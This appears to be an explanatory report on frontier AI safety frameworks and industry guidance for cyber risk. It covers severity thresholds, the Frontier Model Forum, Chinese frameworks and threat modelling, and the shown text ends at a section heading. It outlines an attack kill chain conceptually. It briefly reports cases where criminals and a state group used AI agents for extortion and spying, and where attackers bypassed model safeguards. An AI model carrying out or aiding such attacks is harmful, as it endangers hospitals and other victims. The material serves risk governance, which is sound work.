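# Industry standards for managing frontier AI risk, and how they are applied to cyber capabilities

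## What is a frontier AI framework, and what counts as severe cyber harm?

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable ("frontier") AI models states in advance how it will look for severe risks in them, which findings would call for extra precautions, and what those precautions would be. Some companies call it a frontier safety framework, and others use their own name, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The frameworks cover a few severe risks, mainly that models could help people with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or with cyber attacks.

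### The parts of a framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes five elements that frameworks typically share. A company names the risks, sets thresholds, assesses its models against those thresholds, applies safeguards, and assigns responsibility for the decisions. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of how these elements fit together.

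OpenAI first decides which capabilities to track, using five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must reach a set size. The outcome must be new, meaning that nobody could achieve it at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using older tools (OpenAI suggests those of 2021 as the baseline). The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

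For each area, OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds. "High" marks a capability that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" marks one that opens a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI tests each model during development and again before release, and tries to bring out the full extent of its abilities, since a weak test could place a dangerous model below a threshold. OpenAI commits not to release a model at High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, and in the 2025 text OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards at that level would be.

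OpenAI handles all of this internally. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the outcome. Outside experts may advise but have no vote. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November of that year, also describes the advisory group and the board committee, but says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had begun to redraft the framework.

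### The Seoul commitments

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, put forward the idea of a "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic announced the first one in September 2023. In May 2024, a summit held by the British and South Korean governments in Seoul turned the practice of a few companies into a general expectation. There, 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics, Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, committed to the practice by agreeing to the text that became the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025.

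The commitments are voluntary. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists their three aims: companies should manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for developing them safely, and be suitably open about how they do so. Each company committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government, each framework was to state when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and how the company would stay below that threshold. The companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

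That last promise is strong, but its effect depends on the risk threshold, which the commitments let each company set for itself with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. Some signatories also did not publish a framework. When the Frontier Model Forum counted, twelve developers had published one, and its list did not include Samsung, Zhipu.ai or the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, all of which signed at Seoul. The commitments are voluntary, but SB 53, a California law of September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

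### A cyber attack, step by step

Security specialists describe an attack as a kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker must complete to succeed. The best-known version, from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. A criminal gang trying to extort money from a hospital, for example, would have to complete all seven.

The gang starts with reconnaissance. It scans the hospital's internet-facing machines and learns that staff log in from home through a server running a particular version of a program. It then needs a flaw in that program and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain access. It packages the exploit with malicious software (weaponisation) and sends the package to the server (delivery). The exploit runs and gives the gang control of the server (exploitation). The malicious software installs itself so that it will survive a restart (installation),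 then connects to a machine the gang controls to receive instructions (command and control). In the last stage, which Lockheed Martin calls actions on objectives, the gang does what it broke in to do, and this can take longer than all the earlier stages together. The login server holds no patient records, so the gang collects passwords, acquires an administrator's rights and moves from machine to machine until it reaches the records and the backups. It copies and encrypts them, then sends the ransom note.

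The chain is useful for thinking about AI because the gang has to get through every stage, and the hospital can stop it at any one of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the main industry guidance on the subject, advises developers to find the bottlenecks, the steps that now defeat most attackers, and direct safety work at those. A model that drafts a convincing email to a hospital receptionist gives the gang little help, because the gang could have written the email itself. Finding the flaw in the login program and writing a working exploit would take a specialist whom the gang probably could not have hired, so a model that does both removes a bottleneck.

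Once the program's maker has found the flaw and issued a patch, the gang can exploit it only if the hospital has not installed the patch. A flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it is called a zero-day. Because no patch exists, even a careful hospital is exposed at this step and must rely on catching the intruder later. Nearly every developer in the Forum treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign.

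The maker of the login program could also use the model to find the flaw and repair it before a gang found it. People in the field call this skill "dual use" because it serves both attackers and the people who patch flaws, and their work is identical until they find the flaw. If a developer trained its model to refuse all such requests, defenders would lose its help too.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model that can find software flaws depends partly on time. Attackers can use an exploit the day they write it, while defenders have to install a patch before it protects them, and a hospital may run equipment that it cannot easily switch off for an update. A developer therefore learns little about risk from knowing only that its model can find flaws. It also has to judge whether the model shifts what the Frontier Model Forum calls the attacker-defender balance, which depends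 on who gets the model and how quickly defenders can act on what it finds.

### How severe is severe?

Most attacks on a single hospital fall well below the level of harm at which these frameworks apply. OpenAI gives a figure for that level in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework. California's SB 53, available in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a much lower figure. OpenAI later used the lower figure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document it wrote to meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

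| Text and term defined | Harm to people | Financial harm | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, OpenAI: "severe harm" | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | None in the definition |
| SB 53, as copied by AGORA: "catastrophic risk" | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property" | A single incident; a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
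| Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI: "systemic risk" | "greater than 50 fatalities" | "$1 billion of property damages or losses" | A single incident; the figures illustrate a wider definition |

Taken literally, "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, which is 200 times the Californian figure, and "thousands of people" starts at 2,000, which is 40 times the Californian figure. OpenAI defends its high threshold by arguing that the gravest risks deserve attention in proportion to their size, and adds that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms. It also acknowledges in the newer document that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Neither OpenAI nor California has shown a calculation behind its thresholds. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California State Assembly analysed, used a figure of 100 people, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*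 referred only to "many individuals".

For cyberattacks, the conditions in the last column matter more than the sums. SB 53 covers a model that gives someone expert-level assistance with a biological or chemical weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model itself engages in the conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, this would exclude an attack in which a gang used a model to find the flaw and write the exploit but directed the operation itself, however much damage it caused. Yet the Frontier Model Forum lists this kind of help, which lets people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, as one of the two dangers its members agree on. The other is an attack that a model carries out alone. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both, since it counts a lower barrier to entry for malicious actors among the cyber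 risks.

The words "single incident" also exclude harm that accumulates across many smaller attacks. If a thousand separate attacks on a thousand hospitals each cost $10 million, the total would be $10 billion, but no one attack would come close to California's damage threshold. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such limit, which is appropriate because the danger OpenAI associates with its High threshold for cyber is largely that automation would increase the number of attacks of kinds that already happen. "Property" is also narrower than "economic damage". A factory that stands idle for two weeks because its computers are down has suffered an economic loss, but how much of that loss a court would count as damage to property is debatable.

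The Frontier Model Forum reproduces the cyber thresholds of six members as they stood in January 2026, and none contains a figure for harm. Three use adjectives instead. Google DeepMind writes of "additional expected harm at severe scale", Meta of "widespread economic damage" from fraud, and Microsoft of "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks. Amazon and Anthropic describe what the model can do but don't state the size of the damage. OpenAI gives its figure in a footnote rather than in the thresholds themselves, so other companies' frameworks could also contain figures elsewhere.

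No test can measure in dollars the damage a model would cause. In practice, the developer first decides which kinds of disaster are bad enough to plan for, then sets a threshold based on the capabilities that would make them more likely. A figure for harm helps with the first step, by defining how bad is bad enough. Without one, an outsider has little way to tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "severe".

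### Two precedents

The Forum suggests that developers study past disasters when they work out worst cases, and it names NotPetya and the Morris worm.

The NotPetya malware struck in June 2017. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself through company networks, far beyond Ukraine, and scrambled the data on the machines it reached. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the data back. Its victims included the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The usual estimate of the damage, about $10 billion, came from the White House.

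That estimate is ten times the sum in SB 53 and, at most, a twentieth of the sum in OpenAI's footnote. NotPetya, which many people regard as the most destructive cyber attack so far, would therefore not have counted as "severe harm" under OpenAI's definition, unless one includes losses that the estimate leaves out. A state carried out NotPetya without any help from AI, so a repeat by the same state might not pass OpenAI's test of newness. A repeat by a handful of criminals would pass, because the test depends on who can carry out such an attack and at what cost.

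The Morris worm is a precedent for unintended harm. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to copy itself quietly from computer to computer. He misjudged how often it should do so, and it infected the same machines repeatedly until they stopped working. Within a day it had reached roughly 6,000 of the 60,000 or so computers then on the internet. Estimates of the cost run from $100,000 into the millions, which is small by later standards and too low to meet any definition of severe harm set in dollars. But one person had accidentally disabled a tenth of the network. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some frameworks cover unintended hazards of this kind as well as deliberate misuse.

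### Why 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) wrote that frontier models would exceed what industry expected and transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement itself is weak evidence. CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* called it light on details and noted that most of its three pages restated familiar advice, such as patching quickly and keeping systems offline where possible. The warning carries weight because its signatories see more of what attackers do than they publish, and because one of them tightened its rules at about the same time. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, cut the time that government officials have to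 deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days, and cited AI as the reason.

The developers' own assessments changed just as fast. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe cybersecurity risks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

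## Which industry bodies have published guidance, and what standing does it have?

The Frontier Model Forum has published most of the industry guidance on writing and applying frontier AI frameworks. Other industry bodies issue guidance on AI and security, but most of it concerns protecting AI systems from attackers rather than preventing models from helping attackers. In China, an industry alliance has drawn up safety commitments, and a state-backed laboratory has co-written a framework with its own thresholds. None of these bodies can compel developers to comply.

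### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The membership appears not to have changed since. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director since its first months, named the same six companies in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026. The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that runs to the end of July 2026, includes no announcement of a member joining or leaving after May 2024.

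To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum's *Membership* also requires an applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, show that its safety reviews can lead it to delay or suspend a release, and promise to fund the Forum for at least three years. These conditions are the nearest thing the Forum has to binding rules, but they only require a company to have a review process and don't specify how dangerous a model must be before the review should stop its release.

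The Forum counted twelve developers as having published a framework in 2025, but six of them are not members: Cohere, G42, Magic, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI. No Chinese developer is a member either. The "emerging industry consensus" that the Forum describes therefore refers to agreement among six American companies.

The Forum is also small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The revenue comes from member fees, so the 2025 figure is about $500,000 per company if they all pay the same. Each company has one board seat, and four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs.

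The Forum is registered under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, rather than as a charity. Trade associations may lobby, but the Forum's policy is not to, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not argue for particular measures. The Forum does respond when the government asks for views, and it submitted five public comments between September 2024 and March 2026, including one on draft federal guidance about the misuse of dual-use models and one on the security of AI agents.

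The Forum also funds research. Its four founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The Forum began managing the fund after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. In November 2025, the fund awarded its second round of grants, giving more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on cybersecurity, biosecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents.

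### Seven publications on frameworks

The Forum's guidance comes out of discussions among specialists from the member companies, with some input from outside experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, experts also review every text on cyber risks before publication, because a careful account of how AI could help attackers might itself help them. The precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders can't tell how much the members have withheld.

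The series began in November 2024 with the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, when only a handful of companies had published a framework. It named the five parts of a framework and suggested what belongs in each. For example, a company should explain why it chose its thresholds and state how often it will reassess its models, perhaps each time their capabilities have grown by a factor of two, four or six. If a model passes a threshold before effective safeguards exist, the brief says the company should take "appropriate action", such as restricting further development and release. The Forum noted that every framework published by then contained a commitment of this kind.

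That brief left open how best to express a threshold. The Forum returned to the question in February 2025 with *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which discusses whether to base thresholds on a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, or the computing power used to train it.

In April 2025 the Forum moved from short briefs to longer technical reports on putting a framework into practice. It said it wanted companies to apply their frameworks in similar ways so that outsiders could compare the assurances they give. The first report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, covers how a company can determine whether a model has a dangerous capability. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, published that June, covers how to classify risks and where to set thresholds for them.

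The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) followed twelve days later. It describes the safeguards that members were using or still researching against models that help with weapons of mass destruction, help with advanced cyber attacks, or act or conduct AI research autonomously. It also sets out the known limitations of those safeguards. *Third-Party Assessments*, published in August 2025, discusses the role of outside assessors. The Forum had earlier listed outside assessment as one way to make sure that a company carries out its framework properly.

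The February 2026 cyber report was the first in the technical series to cover a single kind of risk. The Forum had already published a brief on biosafety thresholds in May 2025, and by the end of July 2025 it had also issued briefs on testing models for biological risks, reporting the results and reducing misuse.

Until then, the Forum's main publication on AI and cyber attacks had been *AI for Cyber Defense*, a November 2024 brief written as a starting point for security professionals who want to use frontier models to protect their own networks. It doesn't explain what a model could do for an attacker, which developers also need to know when deciding whether to release one. Since then the Forum has published briefs on incident reporting and on securing AI agents, and its members exchange information about threats privately under a March 2025 agreement.

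### Voluntary, with a possible legal use

The wording of the publications reflects their voluntary status. The Forum called its list of components a "preliminary consensus among member firms" and accepted that a company might meet the Seoul commitments in other ways. Many of the recommendations are phrased as things firms "should consider" or "may" do. A developer that ignored one would not break a promise to the Forum unless it had made the same promise in its own framework.

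The Forum's list of publications also contains no assessment of whether a member has followed the guidance. The list includes briefs, technical reports, comments to government and news.

The guidance could gain force through formal standards or legislation. The Forum's first mandate is to identify good practice and support the development of standards, so formal standards bodies may use its ideas in their documents. In September 2025, for instance, it commented on an outline for a testing standard by NIST, the American federal standards agency. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach incorporating "industry-consensus best practices", which is a weaker duty than having to follow them. The law doesn't name the Forum, but a developer looking for such practices on cyber risk would find few besides the Forum's.

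### What other industry bodies set standards for

Five other bodies are often mentioned alongside the Forum, but none of their main AI documents sets a threshold for severe cyber harm. Three of the bodies work mostly on protecting AI systems.

The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 under OASIS, an organisation that develops technical standards. Five of the Forum's six members, all except Meta, were among its founding sponsors. It works on questions such as how a company can check that nobody has tampered with a model on its way from the developer. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, from July 2025, lists 243 control objectives for organisations that build or use AI services in the cloud. In principle a developer could meet all of them and still sell a model that writes working exploits for its customers, because the matrix covers the security of the service.

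OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, is best known for its Top 10 list of the most critical weaknesses in web applications. It has a similar list for applications built on language models, which ranks prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model will read) first. The Forum's cyber report recommends the web list to developers as evidence of how attackers get into systems. The list is useful background for studying how a model might help an attacker, but developers can't use it to determine how much help would be unacceptable.

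The other two bodies deal with how models behave and how companies release them. MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, published a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It gives a chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard and grades it on a five-point scale, from poor to excellent, according to how often its responses break the benchmark's rules. This is closer to a threshold than anything from the three security bodies, but it measures how a model responds rather than what it is able to do. A model that could find zero-days but reliably refused to discuss hacking would get a good grade, while the Forum's members would treat that ability as a warning sign even if the model usually refused.

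The Partnership on AI, whose members include charities and universities as well as companies, issued its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023. The recommendations vary with how capable a model is and how openly the developer intends to release it, and are most demanding for frontier models. This resembles a tiered framework, but the tiers describe models in general, so a developer could not use them to decide whether a particular result in a hacking test was serious enough to hold back a release.

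### The Chinese commitments and framework

China's AI Industry Alliance published safety commitments in December 2024, and 17 companies signed them, including DeepSeek. The alliance is less independent of government than the Forum, because a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry runs its secretariat. The commitments included setting up teams responsible for safety, testing models for weaknesses, protecting data and being more open about what the companies do. They overlap a good deal with the commitments that companies made in Seoul, but they omit the central promise to hold back any model that exceeds a preset level of risk, and so contain no cyber threshold.

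The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. The yellow line gives early warning, and the red line marks intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. Past the red line, it should suspend development, release or both. Anyone applying the framework also has to consider where the model will be deployed and who might misuse it, as well as what it can do. The laboratory's first round of tests, also in July 2025, placed every model tested below the yellow line for cyber offence.

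On 15 February, two days after the Forum's cyber report appeared, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported a later round of tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested 13 models: eight from Chinese developers, four from members of the Forum (two from Google and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic) and one from xAI. They divided the cyber danger into "uplift", where a model helps a person attack, and "autonomy", where the model carries out the attack itself, and cited Google for the distinction. The Forum's members adopted much the same distinction, so Chinese and American developers have a common description of the danger, even if they don't share thresholds.

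Liu and colleagues measured uplift with hacking puzzles from CyBench, a public benchmark. The models quickly solved puzzles of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long planning or difficult reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at finding and correcting their mistakes. To measure autonomy, the laboratory expanded its own benchmark to 32 simulated environments.

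The finding about a limit to what models could do did not hold for long. The laboratory stopped adding models to its tests at the end of January 2026. Meserole told the subcommittee that in April, Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every CyBench task. The yellow and red lines may still be in the right place, but an assessment of whether the best models have crossed them can go out of date in a few months.

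The framework has no more force than the Forum's reports. Shanghai AI Laboratory can test other companies' models and publish what it finds, but it has no authority to make those companies act on the results.

### Should companies write their own rules?

A threshold determines when a company must delay, restrict or withhold a product it wants to sell, so the company has a reason to prefer a high or vague threshold. People raised this concern as soon as the Forum was founded. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying, told Fortune (2023) that policymakers had to make sure industry's input did not produce lax policies, in effect co-written by the companies that would benefit. He said that anyone who comes to see a policymaker is there to put forward a position on behalf of supporters, who in a corporation's case are its shareholders.

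The Forum's way of working probably adds to the problem. If all six members have to approve a text, they are unlikely to agree to requirements that go much beyond what the most reluctant member already does. The cyber report fits this pattern. It identifies the dangers that worry the members but leaves open how much help to an attacker counts as "significant", even though a company's release might depend on that threshold. There may also be an innocent explanation, since nobody outside the Forum has produced an accepted definition either.

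One remedy would have been to give outsiders a formal role. The Frontier Model Forum said in its founding announcement, *Our purpose*, that it would set up an advisory board within months, with people from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. In 2024 it was still promising a global advisory board of leaders from across the field. The current version of the same page mentions only the operating board, where the members' representatives sit. The Forum consults outside experts on its publications, but they have no vote on what it publishes or which subjects it takes up.

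The usual reply is that good guidance depends on knowledge that only the developers have. They can test a model months before its release and without its safeguards, and they see how customers try to misuse it. Fagan himself accepted a version of this argument. He told Fortune that the technology was so new that lawmakers would have to rely on the industry's expertise, and he expected them to treat the Forum "cautiously, but also take advantage of it". Meserole gave a similar reason for joining the Forum, saying that as models grew more powerful, the public and policymakers would need credible channels for getting information out of the companies.

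This is a good argument for involving the companies, but a weaker one for letting them write the guidance alone. The report on mitigations supports involving them, since outsiders would have struggled to find out which safeguards the members use and where those safeguards fall short. However, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without belonging to the Forum. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Meserole relied on it in his testimony. Much of the other evidence he cited was also public, including academic papers and a post by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Developers' advantage is greatest with unreleased models and records of misuse, and they could share both confidentially with an outside author.

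Fagan said policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence. Three of the Forum's founders are now planning another body of their own, a safety standards organisation without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

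## How does industry guidance get from a feared attack to a threshold?

Before setting a cyber threshold, a developer has to work out which steps of a feared attack a model could make easier, and what capabilities the model would need at those steps. Security specialists call this threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum sets out a procedure for it in its cyber report before it discusses thresholds.

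### From a ransom attack to a test

The Forum describes the procedure in general terms without working through a case, so this section uses an invented one that enlarges the hospital attack described earlier. Two hundred hospitals let their staff log in from home through the same program, and a criminal gang wants to hold all of them to ransom over one weekend. If each hospital lost $10 million, the total would be $2 billion, twice the figure in SB 53. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models a smaller attack of this kind, in which a ransomware gang breaks into a small company through a program exposed to the internet, and its modelling choices show what the steps involve in practice.

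The developer first picks an established description of how attacks work. The Frontier Model Forum suggests Lockheed Martin's kill chain, STRIDE (which sorts threats by type) or MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. ATT&CK lists 14 "tactics", which are aims such as getting in, gaining higher privileges or moving from machine to machine, each divided into specific techniques. Murray and colleagues chose ATT&CK over the kill chain because it can describe both a beginner's short attack and a state's long operation. They kept only tactics whose failure would clearly stop the attack. For the hospitals, a developer might keep five: getting in through the login program, gaining an administrator's rights, moving through the network, copying the records and encrypting them.

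These catalogues describe ordinary attacks, whether or not the attacker uses AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposed a separate catalogue of ways to misuse frontier models. MITRE, the Forum or the developers could build it and perhaps keep it from the public. The Forum's cyber report still points developers to the general catalogues.

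Next the developer writes down its assumptions about the attackers' skills, tools, money and goals, and about which kinds of flaw are in scope. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale that runs from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), and put their ransomware gang at OC3. They also assume that attackers can use everything the model is able to do, because they have bypassed its safeguards or altered a model whose weights are public. In the hospital case, suppose the gang has five members who can rent ransomware and collect a ransom but can't write an exploit. What the gang is assumed to have access to matters a great deal, because if it could buy the exploit from a criminal supplier, the model would save it only the purchase price.

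The developer then writes attack scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum advises starting from the worst outcomes and using past attacks, expert surveys and workshops to find them. Each scenario should name the attacker, the flaw, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) also describes working in the other direction, from what a model can do to how someone might misuse it, and recommends combining the two. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept nine combinations after dropping those that were unrealistic (such as amateurs attacking a power grid), rare, repetitive or unlikely to benefit from AI.

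Once it has a scenario, the developer looks for the steps where AI help would matter. The hospital gang can already write emails and rent ransomware. Its bottlenecks are getting hold of an unknown flaw in the login program and finding enough skilled people to work through 200 networks in a weekend. To save effort, Murray and colleagues did not ask experts about AI's effect on any step that attackers already complete at least 85 percent of the time. Even perfect help would raise the success rate of such a step by less than a fifth.

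The developer then needs a test for each bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum lists five tasks worth testing: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. Each test should show whether the model does the task, or helps with it, significantly better than other available resources. For the hospitals, the developer would test whether the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in login software and find its way through a simulated network.

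Benchmarks often correspond only loosely to the steps of an attack. Murray and colleagues examined about two dozen cyber benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is built from 40 real flaws that people had reported for a reward. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive staff, which several of the nine scenarios depend on. The Forum gives SWE-bench Verified as an example of a benchmark that a company might link to a threat model. It measures how well a model fixes bugs in ordinary software, so a good score is only indirect evidence that the model could help a gang break in.

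Finally, the developer has to keep the threat model up to date. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025 that would have changed the assumptions in many threat models. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent for data extortion against 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. In the second, which Anthropic reported that November, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Criminals also change their methods. According to Murray and colleagues, the ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it. If the hospital gang did the same, a model's refusal to write encryption malware would no longer hinder the attack.

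### Four kinds of threshold

A developer can use threat modelling to identify what to worry about, but must still decide what to base the threshold on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of threshold. The invented examples in this table express the same fear about the hospitals in each of the four ways.

| Kind | Example of a threshold | Main advantage | Main weakness |
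|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training the model took more than 10²⁶ calculations | Easy to measure | Some small models are dangerous and some large ones are harmless |
| Capability | The model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in login software | Developers can test it | Ignores who will use the model, and where |
| Outcome | The model would let a gang with no exploit writer shut down 200 hospitals | Tied to a specific harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to write and to test |
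| Risk | Release would add a yearly chance of more than 1 in 1,000 of an attack costing $1 billion | States the danger itself | Nobody can yet estimate it reliably |

Compute thresholds are based on the observation that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. This connection weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends compute only as a first filter.

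Risk thresholds are at the other extreme. Aviation regulators use them to set the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little history, and their models might fail in ways nobody has seen. Setting a risk threshold also requires someone to say openly how much harm is acceptable in exchange for the benefits, and the Forum thinks a company shouldn't decide that alone.

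Murray and colleagues tried to calculate the risk, and their results show that reliable figures are still a long way off. They asked nine security experts how much AI would change each part of the ransomware scenario. They put the same questions to five simulated experts, created by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 different professional backgrounds. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The team calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It published them so that experts could see where they disagree.

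Capability thresholds became the usual choice as a compromise between thresholds based on computation and those based on the probability of disaster. Capabilities indicate danger more directly than the amount of computation does, and developers can test them before release, unlike the probability of disaster. Outcome thresholds are a similar compromise, and Meta is the only Forum member that uses them for cyber risks.

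Murray and colleagues object that a developer that never measures risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient. Jackson and colleagues add that a capability threshold gives a yes-or-no answer when the evidence supports only a degree of likelihood. They would rather use Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain facts by probabilities, so that the estimate changes with each new test result or attack.

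The Frontier Model Forum is probably right that risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough to base a release decision on, but testing capabilities instead doesn't remove the uncertainty. The Forum's 2025 report on risk taxonomy explains that frameworks usually have two thresholds. A model that reaches the first, an "enabling capability threshold", could cause extreme harm without safeguards. The developer then has to decide whether the model, with its safeguards, meets a further threshold for acceptable release or continued training. It bases that decision on the tests, the expected strength of the safeguards and how well society could cope, so the decision is a judgement about risk, usually made without a numerical estimate.

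For frontier risks in general, including cyber, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether relevant capabilities have changed materially. Developers would then not have to fully assess every minor release.

The result depends heavily on the reference model. A developer that always compares a new model with the previous one can miss a change that builds up slowly, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep" in its 2025 report. If each of seven successive models cuts the time an attack takes by 10 percent, no single step looks alarming, but together they cut the time by more than half. A fixed reference point, such as the tools available in 2023, avoids this problem. However, the Forum worries that it would hold back careful companies while less careful ones went ahead, and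 that it would ignore changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. The Forum hasn't chosen between the two approaches.

### Where the members agree

The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the non-expert threshold if it can significantly help people with limited security expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, by reducing the skill, resources or time they need. It reaches the automation threshold if it can carry out an attack from beginning to end without human intervention. An automated system would not be limited to the speed of human operators, and could attack many targets at once without stopping.

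The non-expert threshold closely follows one for biological weapons in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The Forum cautioned that information alone may not be enough for a biological attack, because the attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. A hacker faces fewer obstacles. If a model writes a working exploit for the hospital gang, the gang can use it the same afternoon. The same uplift (the improvement in what a person can do with the model compared with other available tools) therefore probably brings an attacker closer to causing harm in cyber than in biology.

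The Forum's guidance is unclear about how much of an attack a model must automate to cross the automation threshold. It first describes the threshold as the ability to "fully automate end-to-end cyberattacks without human interventions", but on the same page it describes the risk as systems that can automate "portions or the entirety" of an attack. The Chinese spying campaign, in which people still handled 10 to 20 percent of the tactical work, would meet the broader description but not the narrower one. A developer that adopted the narrower one could release a model that does nearly all of an attack, as long as the model needed a person to approve a few steps.

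### "Significant" has no definition

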